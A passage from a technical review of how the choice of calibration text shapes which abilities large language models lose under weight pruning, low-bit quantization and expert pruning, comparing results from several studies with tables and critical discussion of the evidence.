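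The balanced mixture takes 32 of its 128 sequences from each of four pools of text, one per ability. Xu and colleagues also varied the proportions, and these experiments are probably the best evidence that the calibration text causes the pattern of loss. In the table below, only the share of text on one subject changes, while the calibration set stays the same size.

| Share of calibration text on the subject | Code retained with that share of code | Mathematics retained with that share of mathematics |
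|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| One-sixth | 39.9–44.2 | 28.1–31.6 |
| One-quarter | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| One-half | 58.5 | 42.5 |

Each ability rises steadily with its share of the calibration text, and the first few sequences matter most. Including about 21 sequences of code, a sixth of the set, roughly doubles the programming ability the model retains. The trend holds even without the figures for a share of zero, which are slightly suspect because each matches another result to two decimal places. The code figure, 19.87, is the same as for MetaMath alone, and the mathematics figure, 18.64, is the same as for Wikipedia alone. This could be coincidence or a copying error.

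These returns also explain why the balanced mixture has the best total. Doubling the code share to one half raises the code score by six points but lowers mathematics by nearly ten and general ability by about eight. Smaller changes to the proportions have little effect. When Xu and colleagues moved each share by 15 percent in either direction, the total fell by at most 1.5 points.

The main pattern holds on two other models at the same sparsity. Qwen2.5-7B pruned with SparseGPT retained 6.3 percent of its coding ability with C4, 39.2 percent with MetaMath and 62.9 percent with the balanced mixture. LLaMA-3.1-70B retained 30.2, 46.2 and 68.5 percent. The larger model lost much less overall, perhaps because it has more weights to spare, but the choice of calibration text still changed how much coding ability it retained by 38 points. MetaMath again preserved mathematics best of the three,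 and C4 again preserved general ability better than MetaMath.

Some of the differences in how well abilities survive pruning don't depend on the calibration text. In every SparseGPT row of the first LLaMA-3.1-8B table, commonsense retains over 80 percent, even when the calibration set contains only mathematics. Code and mathematics also suffer most under magnitude pruning, which uses no text. Guessing explains part of this, and code and mathematics may also be more fragile, since one wrong step can ruin a program or a long calculation. A later section discusses how to separate these two effects.

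### How an average can miss the damage

Averages hid losses in Xu and colleagues' results by leaving out the ability that collapsed and by letting gains and losses cancel. Both problems can occur in the same experiment. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, removed whole channels from Qwen2.5-14B, using a calibration set that mixed Wikipedia and web pages with code and mathematics. They scored the result only on six commonsense tests, which left out code and mathematics. At 25 percent pruning, mean accuracy was 53.96 percent with a single source and 53.94 percent with the mixture, but PIQA rose by 3.8 points and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell by 3.4.

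At 50 percent pruning, the mixture led by about 1.5 points, and Wu and colleagues concluded that it was better overall. They may be right, but they did not measure the abilities that the added code and mathematics text would most obviously protect. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the benefit to those abilities could be many times larger than 1.5 points.

A test on which the original model did badly can greatly change the average retention, because each score is divided by the original model's score. Xu and colleagues dropped one question-answering test from a later comparison because the unpruned model got only about 6 percent of it right. The average also weights abilities equally, which may not match anyone's use. A company that compresses a model to write software should care about the code column and could reasonably ignore the overall average.

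### More pruning, and the difference between the methods

The next table shows how LLaMA-3.1-8B changes as Wanda removes more of its weights, with C4 as the calibration source throughout. Xu and colleagues also tested the 2:4 pattern.

| Sparsity | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2 | 98.9 | 101.2 | 103.7 |
| 30% | 97.8 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 88.4 |
| 40% | 91.1 | 96.5 | 77.7 | 64.7 |
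| 50% | 77.4 | 91.7 | 43.4 | 32.3 |
| 60% | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| 50%, in a 2:4 pattern | 39.8 | 78.7 | 3.3 | 13.4 |

At 20 percent sparsity there is no selective loss. As sparsity rises, mathematics falls first, then code collapses between 50 and 60 percent. The effect of the calibration source also grows. Under SparseGPT, the balanced mixture's lead over C4 in total retention was 4.6 points at 30 percent sparsity, 9.6 at 40, 17.2 at 50 and 18.8 at 60. On Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 3.1 to 23.9 points. This makes sense if light pruning can mostly remove weights that matter little for any text, while heavy pruning must also remove weights that matter for some texts, with the calibration data determining which ones.

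The last row also bears on the old result that calibration text barely matters. Xu and colleagues describe that result as coming from sparsity of 50 percent or less, which implies mild pruning. But Williams and Aletras used the 2:4 pattern, and on LLaMA-3.1-8B under Wanda that pattern did as much damage as removing 60 percent of the weights without a fixed pattern. Their models were older, so the comparison is rough. Still, they probably missed the effect mainly because their sources and tasks were too alike, rather than because they pruned too little.

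The effect of calibration text also depends on the pruning method. At 60 percent sparsity on LLaMA-3.1-8B, total retention varied by 18.8 points across calibration texts under SparseGPT and by 4.4 under Wanda. SparseGPT probably depends more on the text because it also refits the surviving weights to that text, though Xu and colleagues note that the spread alone doesn't prove this. Testing it would require changing the refitting and the choice of which weights to remove separately.

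Wanda appears stable across calibration sources partly because it performed badly with all of them. It never retained more than 17 percent of this model's code ability, which left little room for the sources to differ. On Qwen2.5-7B, which Wanda damaged less, code retention ranged from 8.7 percent with C4 to 48.7 percent with IGSP, so the choice of calibration text can strongly affect Wanda's results.

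The effect seems to be absent in some settings. When Wanda removed 40 percent of the weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B, calibrating on the balanced mixture retained 74.6 percent of code ability, compared with 76.8 percent for C4, 81.3 for Wikipedia and 80.6 for MBPP's own training problems. None of these models scored close to the floor, so a benefit from code text could have shown up, but it didn't. With SparseGPT at the same sparsity, however, calibrating on MBPP text retained 91.4 percent of code ability, about 19 points more than C4.

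In the same experiment with SparseGPT, each calibration source better preserved the ability it matched. Calibrating on MBPP retained 91.4 percent of code ability and 67.4 percent of mathematics ability, while calibrating on GSM8K retained 76.3 percent and 87.5 percent. The runs differed only in their 128 calibration sequences. General retention was also lower with MBPP, at 76.5 percent, compared with 87.2 percent with GSM8K and 90.9 percent with C4.

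### Is C4 good or bad for code?

Xu and colleagues find that calibrating on C4 destroys coding ability almost completely, while He and colleagues recommend C4 for preserving it. The two claims conflict less than they appear to, because He and colleagues compare C4 only with WikiText and SlimPajama, a general training mixture.

C4's advantage there is also small. He et al. write that C4 "dramatically improves" code generation on LLaMA3-8B, scoring 44.29 against 34.83 for Wikipedia. The 34.83 matches the GPTQ result with WikiText, but their fuller table gives C4 a score of 35.80 under GPTQ, less than one point ahead. Under SparseGPT, C4 scored 15.88, SlimPajama 15.77 and WikiText 15.34. Even in this experiment, C4 did worse on code than CodeQA, which is text about code and scored 19.28 under SparseGPT.

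Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to sparsity, which is partly right. At 40 percent sparsity under SparseGPT, C4 retained 72.0 percent of code ability and three other general sources retained between 72.3 and 73.4 percent, so code ability had not collapsed and C4 had no advantage. With heavier pruning, C4's retention collapsed to 0.4 percent, while Wikipedia did slightly better at 7.1 percent.

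C4's creators discarded pages containing curly brackets to keep code out. Some code will have slipped through, because not every language uses curly brackets, but 128 random passages probably contain very little of it. This casts doubt on He and colleagues' suggestion that calibrating on C4 preserves coding ability because C4 comes from a web crawl.

### Calibration text written by the model

Someone compressing a model may lack a suitable collection of code or mathematics. Xu and colleagues propose Information-Guided Self-Calibration for Pruning (IGSP), in which the original model writes the calibration text. IGSP prompts the model for four kinds of passage, such as Python functions and word problems, and discards passages whose perplexity falls outside the range typical of real text on that subject. It then picks 32 of each kind from the rest, preferring those that repeat the fewest four-word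 sequences.

On LLaMA-3.1-8B this came within 1.7 points of the balanced mixture in total retention, and on Qwen2.5-7B it did slightly better than the mixture (75.8 against 74.0). Self-Cal, an earlier method in which the model generates text without being asked for particular subjects, retained 26.4 percent of code ability on LLaMA-3.1-8B. This was only half as much as the balanced mixture retained, but C4 retained almost none. The calibration text evidently doesn't need to come from real programs, as long as it exercises the model in roughly the right way.

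It's less clear which part of IGSP accounts for its gains. Removing the separate prompts for each ability lowered total retention by 12.3 points at 60 percent sparsity, more than removing either filter did, so Xu and colleagues conclude that covering every ability matters most. But when they kept the four kinds of passage and chose among them at random, the total was 49.2, only 2.5 points above Self-Cal. Adding both filters then raised it by 7.9 points. Covering every ability and selecting good passages each seem to help little without the other.

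On Qwen2.5-7B, the perplexity filter would exclude hardly any general text, because its permitted range ran from 4.9 to 474.1. IGSP still beat the balanced mixture on that model.

### Does a simple property of the text predict the damage?

Xu and colleagues looked for measurable features of calibration text that predict which abilities survive pruning. They measured six properties of each of their 15 sources and correlated these with retention of the four abilities under both pruning methods, which made 48 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three of the tests should look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

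The one correlation that survived was under Wanda, where calibration sources with more repetition, measured by the share of four-word sequences that recur, preserved less general ability (a rank correlation of −0.79). It held when Xu and colleagues left out any one of the 15 sources. The correlation under SparseGPT had the same direction but was weaker and didn't survive.

Calibration text with high perplexity under the original model, such as web pages, tended to preserve general ability, while low-perplexity text, such as worked mathematics, tended to preserve code and mathematics. Perplexity's correlation with retained general ability was 0.71 under Wanda and 0.55 under SparseGPT. Its correlation was −0.59 with retained code ability under SparseGPT and −0.53 with retained mathematical ability under Wanda. None of these correlations was significant after the correction, although the 0.71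 came close, and Xu and colleagues describe them as exploratory.

Even if the perplexity pattern is real, it may only reflect subject matter. MetaMath has a perplexity of 2.2, compared with 8.3 for C4, and the low-perplexity sources are nearly all mathematics or code. Separating the two effects would require mathematics with high perplexity and prose with low perplexity. The repetition result has a similar weakness, because the most repetitive sources, MBPP, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, are all collections of short, uniform problems. The correlations also come from pruning at 40 percent sparsity, where sources differ much less than at 60 percent. The mixture experiments are far better evidence because Xu and colleagues changed the text themselves.

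### Results on new tests

The balanced mixture's code and mathematics pools include training problems from MBPP and GSM8K, whose separate test problems count towards the score. Part of the mixture's advantage could therefore come from familiarity with those tests. To check this, Xu and colleagues scored the models on a second suite. SparseGPT gave these results at 60 percent sparsity on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

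| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 44.2 | 71.3 | 6.8 | 55.2 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K | 44.8 | 62.8 | 7.0 | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| MetaMath | 52.6 | 64.4 | 29.7 | 79.5 | 56.6 |
| Balanced mixture | 52.5 | 74.1 | 56.8 | 74.2 | 64.4 |

The balanced mixture still has the best total, calibrating on C4 still badly damages code ability, and calibrating on mathematics text still protects mathematical ability. The new code tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add only partly independent evidence, because they largely reuse the problems of HumanEval and MBPP with stricter checks on the answers. They show that the code result holds under those checks, but not that it extends to other kinds of programming.

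The mathematics tests are a better check. SVAMP is a set of short word problems, and MathQA is multiple-choice. The easier format may be why pruning with C4 appears to retain 55 percent of mathematical ability on these tests but only 14.5 percent on the original ones. If so, much of the apparent collapse in mathematics under C4 depends on the choice of test.

The results for general ability changed most between the original and new tests. On the original tests, C4 preserved general ability better than MetaMath, by 60.7 to 46.2 percent. On the new tests, which were a reading-comprehension test and a set of factual questions, MetaMath did better, by 52.6 to 44.2 percent. Across all the calibration texts, the general-ability rankings from the two sets of tests are essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.07), and Xu and colleagues say they interpret these results only qualitatively.

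That undermines half of the double dissociation between general ability and mathematics on this model. The original tests may have measured something narrower than general ability, such as the ability to complete a passage of prose, which C4 would exercise and MetaMath wouldn't. On Qwen2.5-7B, the dissociation also appeared on the new tests. C4 retained 59.9 percent of general ability and MetaMath 46.0 percent, while for mathematics C4 retained 70.3 percent and MetaMath 87.1 percent.

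## Quantization: when the calibration source changes what is lost

Pruning 60 percent of a model's weights does so much damage that the choice of calibration text greatly affects what is lost. Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually does far less damage, and by 2024 there was good evidence that the choice of text hardly mattered with 4-bit rounding.

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, tested calibration sets that should have affected the results if any could. Their standard set came from RedPajama, an open reproduction of the training corpus for Meta's first Llama model. The alternatives were random punctuation marks, the full test questions and answers of PIQA and of ARC-Challenge (the harder part of the ARC science questions), and 2,009 sentences translated into 205 languages. They quantized OPT-6.7B,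 Llama-1 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B. They used GPTQ and AWQ to store weights in 4 bits, and SmoothQuant to store both weights and activations in 8 bits.

Calibrating on punctuation under GPTQ made OPT-6.7B clearly worse in both perplexity and accuracy, while the other five models did about as well as they had with RedPajama. OPT-6.7B also got much worse under both GPTQ and AWQ when calibrated on most languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, but the newer models barely changed. Calibrating on the test's own questions and answers brought no statistically significant gain on any model.

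Paglieri and colleagues explain the contrast by looking at activations. OPT has a few extremely active inputs, and its activations vary from one language to another. The newer models show much the same pattern whatever they process. If so, the matrix H that GPTQ computes from the calibration text would also be similar for quite different texts, and the choice of text would matter little. The number of bits also matters, since at 8 bits even OPT was unaffected.

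These results are solid evidence about perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, the only things measured. ARC-Challenge has about 1,200 questions, so sampling error alone is roughly 1.5 points, and a real effect of two points could easily have gone unnoticed. No test required the models to write a program or work through a long calculation. The conclusion that calibration data no longer matters for modern models was therefore broader than the evidence.

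### Reasoning models at 3 bits

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which gives small errors more chances to build up. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, quantized several such models, including a family with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. At 4 bits the damage was small. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7 percent on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, and lost 1.4 points under AWQ and 2.1 under GPTQ. At 3 bits it lost 16.6 points under AWQ and 10.7 under GPTQ. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, as on the easier problems in GSM8K.

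Quantizing to 3 bits does enough damage that the choice of calibration text can affect which abilities are lost. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested this by using GPTQ at 3 bits on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. They compared calibration on UltraChat, WikiText and C4 with calibration on two sets of worked reasoning written by the uncompressed model, one on mathematics and one on competitive programming.

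When calibrated on WikiText, the quantized model averaged 28 percent accuracy and used about 30,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. Calibrating on the mathematical reasoning instead raised the average to 65 percent and reduced the reasoning to about 12,000 tokens, closer to the original model's 73 percent and 8,500 tokens. Both sets of reasoning led to higher accuracy and shorter answers than any of the three general sources.

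Changing the calibration text moved accuracy by 37 points, far more than in any of the 2024 experiments. The longer outputs are probably part of the same problem as the lost accuracy, because a damaged model that repeats itself without reaching an answer scores badly and uses more tokens. It's less clear which property of the calibration text mattered. The reasoning sets differed from WikiText in subject, length and format, and the model itself had generated them. The average score also can't show whether calibrating on WikiText damaged some abilities more than others.

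The remaining experiments by Lian and colleagues do show a selective loss, but a simple account of calibration doesn't explain it. They calibrated on the mathematical reasoning text throughout, which should have favoured the abilities that the hardest tests measure. They also included HQQ, a method that needs no calibration data. The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B. The general column averages HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), PIQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions.

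| Version of Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | MBPP | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 63.7 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 63.3 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 61.0 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 20.0 | 89.0 | 41.0 | 60.3 |
| HQQ, 3 bits (no calibration text) | 26.7 | 93.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 |

HQQ uses no calibration data, yet it lost about two-thirds of the AIME score and 26 points on MBPP, but only one point on the general tests. Rounding to the nearest value at 4 bits, which also uses no calibration data, cut AIME from 76.7 to 50.0 and MBPP from 92 to 65, while the general average rose slightly. The choice of calibration data cannot have caused these losses. The tests are small (30 problems for AIME and 100 for each of the others), but HQQ's fall from 23 correct AIME answers to 8 is unlikely to be due to chance.

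Low-bit rounding therefore seems to harm long reasoning by itself, and a badly chosen calibration set adds to the harm. On this model, calibrating on reasoning text prevented most of the loss with GPTQ but not with AWQ. But which method does better varies by model. On Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, AWQ at 3 bits lost 1.6 points on the reasoning tests and GPTQ lost 9.7.

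### Small effects on multiple-choice tests

If 3-bit GPTQ is this sensitive to its calibration text, ordinary models should show the effect too. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) tested this in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, using a larger and more careful design. Their study covered six models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and six quantization methods that use calibration data. They repeated each main comparison with four random seeds and measured accuracy on ten tests, nearly all multiple-choice.

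Their general calibration set was a sample of the Pile. The mixed set kept 128 documents from the Pile and added 80 made from training questions for four groups of tests: MMLU (a wide range of exam subjects), ARC, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag. They chose these because models had lost most on such tests in an earlier scan at 2 bits. The next table gives the change in mean accuracy, in percentage points, after switching from the general set to the mixed set.

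| Method | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignRound V2 | +1.83 | +0.36 | +0.01 |
| OmniQuant | +1.78 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| AQLM | +0.73 | not tested | not tested |
| GPTQ | −0.44 | +0.23 | −0.07 |
| AWQ | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Changing the calibration source makes no visible difference at 4 bits and almost none at 3 bits. At 2 bits, the gain for SignRound V2 is reasonably secure, because it appeared in all six models and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.91 to 2.75 points. SignRound V2 repeatedly adjusts the rounding and the spacing between permitted values to lower the reconstruction error. OmniQuant, in the version tested here, learns where to clip extreme weights. Its gain is calculated without Mistral-7B, which had already collapsed at 2 bits. With that model included, the gain falls to 1.20 points and the interval includes zero. The interval also includes zero for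 AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from a learned table.

The near-zero results for GPTQ and AWQ at 2 bits are weak evidence that the calibration text doesn't matter. Both methods left the models at about 31 percent on average, close to chance on these ten tests, so there was almost no ability left for a better text to protect. On Llama-3.1-70B, where 2-bit GPTQ stayed slightly above that level, the mixture raised accuracy by 2.33 points, from 36.7 to 39.0 percent. The source of the text seems to matter most when compression has significantly damaged the model but hasn't yet destroyed most of its ability.

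The evidence doesn't establish that methods with repeated adjustments are generally more sensitive to the calibration source, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that they are. When they switched off those adjustments in SignRound, leaving only a data-weighted choice of scales, the gain at 2 bits disappeared (−0.05 points). But that version was also far more damaged to begin with, averaging 38.5 percent against 53.7 percent for the full method. At 3 bits, where all the methods still worked, the average gain was only 0.06 points larger for SignRound and OmniQuant than for GPTQ and AWQ, with a wide interval around the difference.

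The gains that did occur were selective. Across five models under SignRound V2 at 2 bits, scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag rose by an average of 3.86 points, while scores on five tests with no training questions in the calibration mixture rose by 0.20. Marking wrong answers as correct in the calibration questions preserved about 90 percent of the overall gain, so most of it can't have come from learning the answers. However, some calibration questions match test questions, and Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how much that helped.

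Even in this favourable case, the better calibration text recovered only about 17 percent of the accuracy lost to 2-bit rounding. Other text might recover more, but this evidence suggests that most of the loss would have occurred with either of the two texts tested.

The 0.23 points for GPTQ at 3 bits here is far smaller than the 37 points in the experiment on Qwen3-4B. Both teams used the same basic format, with a separate scale for each group of 128 weights. The most likely reason seems to be that the tests differed. A model can pick the right option out of four by scoring it only slightly higher than the others, whereas a reasoning model has to remain coherent for thousands of tokens. The calibration texts differed as well, since Jiang and colleagues changed a minority of a general calibration set and Lian and colleagues replaced all of it with the model's own reasoning. Running both kinds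 of test on the same quantized models would help separate these explanations.

### A loss in science after calibration on mathematics and code

Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example, in *GSQ*, of a selective loss that partly disappeared with different calibration text. Their method starts from a GPTQ solution and uses gradient descent to learn which permitted value each weight should take, again to lower reconstruction error. They used it to compress only the expert sub-networks of Kimi-K2.5, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, to about 2 bits.

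The compressed model stayed close to the original on AIME and improved slightly on MATH500, another mathematics test, but it fell from 89.3 to 76.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Dadgarnia and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the calibration set, OpenThoughts, is a collection of worked reasoning that leans heavily towards mathematics and code. The scores alone therefore don't establish that scientific knowledge occupies a more fragile part of the network than mathematical skill. The calibration set had 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, 64 times the usual amount, so if the text did cause the loss, a small sample wasn't the reason.

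The programming result is a reason for some caution about the scores. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the 2-bit model scored 69.4 and the original scored 61.4. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model's programming ability. Dadgarnia and colleagues note that the original scored below its published figure in their setup, which they attribute to differences in how the test was run.

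They then quantized the next model, Kimi-K2.6, with a broader mixture of OpenThoughts, OpenPlatypus (a set of instructions and questions added partly for its science content) and FineWeb-Edu (a collection of educational web pages). This time GPQA fell by only 4.1 points, from 87.2 to 83.2. Because the model and the calibration text both changed, Dadgarnia and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mixture. Kimi-K2.6 may tolerate 2-bit rounding better, or its science knowledge may be more robust. They also left out the tests that didn't run stably on K2.6, so the two sets of results don't cover the same abilities.

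A better experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, and changed only the calibration set.

| Version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 |
| 2 bits, OpenThoughts | 86.7 | 70.7 | 79.8 |
| 2 bits, broader mixture | 86.7 | 76.8 | 81.4 |

With OpenThoughts as calibration data, the model lost 13.1 points on GPQA and 6.7 on AIME, which again looks like a selective loss of science. With the mixture, it lost 7.1 points on GPQA and the same 6.7 on AIME. Nearly all of the apparent selectivity disappeared, but the model was still clearly worse than the original on both benchmarks.

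The recovery of 6.1 points on GPQA Diamond amounts to 12 of the 198 questions, and Dadgarnia and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so this result alone is suggestive at best. The gain of 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro adds support, because that test has about 12,000 questions and the choice of questions would rarely produce such a difference by chance. Ruling out luck in the choice of calibration samples would still require repeated runs with fresh samples from the same sources. In the pruning experiments by Williams and Aletras, scores on some tests varied by several points depending on which samples were drawn.

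### Whether AWQ is an exception

AWQ has a reputation for being insensitive to its calibration text. It uses less information from the text than GPTQ does, and Lin and colleagues found that mismatched text hurt it much less than GPTQ at 3 bits. Jiang and colleagues found changes of a few hundredths of a point at 3 and 4 bits.

He et al. got very different results. When they quantized LLaMA3-8B to 4 bits with AWQ, calibrating on data from the matching subject raised the score for each ability by about four to six points.

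These studies differ in several ways. He and colleagues filled the whole calibration set with one subject and compared it with Wikipedia text. Jiang and colleagues used a mixture of mostly general text, and their baseline, the Pile, already contains some code and mathematics. He and colleagues also tested code generation, which Jiang and colleagues did not. The choice of model explains less, because both studies include the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The form of the tests doesn't explain the commonsense gain, because several of Jiang and colleagues' ten tests also measure common sense.

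The size of the gains is harder to reconcile. A calibration set can protect only what compression would otherwise destroy. In the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, 4-bit AWQ with general text lowered scores by less than one point on average, so there weren't five points to recover. Either the 4-bit models of He and colleagues had lost an unusual amount of ability, or calibration on the right subject pushed them above the original models, which would need another explanation. The first may have happened, since their GPTQ and AWQ baselines differ by more than five points on mathematics at the same bit width.

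For now, AWQ seems less sensitive to the calibration source than GPTQ, but not immune to it. The missing experiment would use AWQ to quantize a reasoning model to 3 bits, calibrating once on WikiText and once on reasoning text. Lian and colleagues varied the calibration source only for GPTQ.

Work on a related technique, KV cache compression, weakly supports the idea that methods using less information from the calibration text are less sensitive to the choice of text. The KV cache stores intermediate values for the tokens a model has already read. *Block-GTQ* (Liang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) compresses this cache, using calibration text only to decide which parts of the cached values get more bits. On two reasoning models, replacing WikiText with mathematics problems for calibration changed AIME scores by between −1.25 and +2.08 points, with no consistent direction.

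They also tested how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finds facts planted in long documents. Calibrating on code instead of WikiText lowered the score by 3.7 points at 2 bits and 0.3 at 3 bits, which fits the pattern for bit width. But halving the amount of WikiText from 2,048 to 1,024 tokens lowered the 2-bit score by 4.1 points, more than the switch to code did. Some of the difference between sources is therefore probably due to instability at 2 bits.

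### When to suspect the calibration set

There is good reason to suspect the calibration set when a model has 3 bits per weight or fewer, the quantization method fitted its rounding to the calibration text, and that text contained little that exercised the lost ability. The suspicion should be stronger if the ability requires long written answers, as competition mathematics does. It should be weaker for a recent model at 4 bits whose scores have dropped on multiple-choice tests, where most of the controlled comparisons find almost no effect. The results of He and colleagues are the main reason not to dismiss the calibration set even in that case.

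The thresholds are rough. A larger model may tolerate 3 bits as well as a small one tolerates 4, so the measured damage is a better guide than the bit width. If the compressed model scores close to the original overall, there was little loss for the calibration text to affect. If it scores near chance on everything, changing the text may not help, even though it would matter at a milder setting.

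The most direct way to check whether calibration data caused a loss is to quantize the model again with text that covers the lost ability. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this removed almost all of the extra loss in science. Testing a calibration-free method at the same bit width also helps, but the result is easier to misread. When a model quantized with HQQ loses competition mathematics and keeps general knowledge, low precision is evidently enough to produce that pattern without a calibration set. The calibration set may still be a cause of the same pattern in a GPTQ model, since better text might have prevented the loss.

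## Removing whole experts from mixture-of-experts models

Quantization changes every weight slightly, whereas expert pruning deletes millions of weights together. A mixture-of-experts layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

where x is the layer's input for one token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives to that expert. The sum covers only the experts that the router picks for the token, which in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B means 8 of the 128 in each layer. After pruning, the router picks from the remaining experts, so a token that would have gone to a deleted expert goes to the next-ranked survivor. The simplest methods don't adjust the survivors to make up for the loss.

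### Ranking experts by their response to the text

*AIMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of using calibration text to rank experts. Each method runs the text through the model, scores every expert and deletes the lowest-scoring ones in each layer.

| Score | What it measures for each expert |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The number of tokens the router sends to it |
| SEER | The sum of the router's weights on those tokens |
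| EAN (expert activation norm) | The sum of the sizes of its outputs on those tokens |
| REAP | The average, over those tokens, of the router's weight times the output's size |

In symbols, the REAP score of expert i is

sᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σ gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where nᵢ is the number of tokens sent to the expert and the sum runs over those tokens.

Dividing by nᵢ can reverse the ranking of two experts. Suppose the router sends 10,000 tokens of web text to expert A and 50 to expert B, gives both experts the same weight, and B's outputs are three times as large. Frequency, SEER and EAN all rank A far above B, while REAP ranks B higher. REAP therefore doesn't penalise an expert for being rarely used. But its average still depends on the calibration text. If B produces large outputs for program code but small ones for the few web tokens it receives, REAP will delete it too. An expert that receives no calibration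 tokens scores zero on frequency, SEER and EAN and has no REAP average, so it looks useless.

Liu and colleagues used 4.2 million tokens of web text from C4, 16 times the usual sample for weight pruning. On average, each expert in Qwen3-30B would receive about 260,000 of them. Few experts can have gone completely unused, so the usual problem is probably an expert that the router rarely selects, or gives little weight, on web text.

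Liu and colleagues' own score, AIMER, uses no text. It divides the average absolute value of all an expert's weights by their root mean square. For example, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) score 1, and (2, 0, 0, 0) score 0.5. AIMER deletes the experts with the highest scores, whose weights are the most even. It isn't obvious why this should work, and the support is mostly empirical. In most of the models they checked, the outputs of the experts AIMER kept were less similar to one another than those of the full set, which suggests that it deletes redundant experts. Scoring takes at most about two seconds, compared with one to three hours for REAP.

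### Code disappears when web text picks the experts

The next table shows how Qwen3-30B performed after Liu and colleagues deleted half its experts. The Frequency, EAN and REAP pruning methods all used the same C4 text for calibration. The code score averages LiveCodeBench with HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions, and the mathematics score averages GSM8K and MATH-500. Another language model graded the writing.

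| Ranking | Code | Mathematics | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9 | 86.2 | 64.4 | 73.7 |
| REAP | 4.6 | 84.9 | 22.6 | 62.8 |
| EAN | 0.0 | 34.1 | 52.2 | 69.7 |
| Frequency | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 43.7 |
| AIMER (no text) | 36.1 | 57.9 | 41.3 | 63.8 |
| Random removal | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 40.9 |

REAP preserved nearly all of Qwen3's mathematical ability and almost none of its coding ability. With the same calibration text, EAN did much worse than REAP on mathematics and much better on writing. Changing only the scoring formula therefore produced a double dissociation between mathematics and writing. The experts must differ in some way to allow this, but someone who saw only the REAP model would draw quite different conclusions about which of Qwen3's abilities are fragile from someone who saw only the EAN model.

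Removing just a quarter of the experts produced an even larger gap between multiple-choice and code performance. When the experts were scored by frequency, the model's multiple-choice average fell only from 73.7 to 73.2, while its code score fell from 61.9 to zero.

To test whether the calibration text was responsible, Liu and colleagues repeated the REAP runs with programming instructions and answers in place of C4, and with two mixtures, keeping the amount of text about the same. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B with half the experts removed.

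| How the experts were chosen | ERNIE code | ERNIE writing | ERNIE multiple choice | Qwen3 code | Qwen3 writing | Qwen3 multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.7 | 47.9 | 72.1 | 61.9 | 64.4 | 73.7 |
| REAP, C4 | 1.2 | 19.9 | 59.2 | 4.6 | 22.6 | 62.8 |
| REAP, code text | 45.7 | 20.4 | 57.7 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 59.6 |
| REAP, half code, half C4 | 43.4 | 21.8 | 58.6 | 54.5 | 32.9 | 66.6 |
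| REAP, one-quarter code | 30.1 | 23.6 | 59.8 | 54.7 | 30.1 | 67.0 |
| AIMER (no text) | 16.3 | 21.7 | 59.8 | 36.1 | 41.3 | 63.8 |
| Random removal | 11.6 | 15.8 | 58.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 40.9 |

When calibrated on code, Qwen3 kept 95 percent of its code score after losing half its experts. The same number of experts were removed in every case, so too little remaining capacity can't by itself explain the collapse under C4. Calibrating on code lowered multiple-choice scores by only about three points compared with C4.

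On both models, the mixture with one-quarter code beat pure C4 on all three abilities. Code text would be expected to help with code, but it's less clear why it would help with creative writing or multiple choice on Qwen3. Perhaps C4 covers less of what the model does than its reputation as general text suggests. These runs didn't test mathematics, so they don't show whether code text would have preserved Qwen3's mathematical ability as C4 did.

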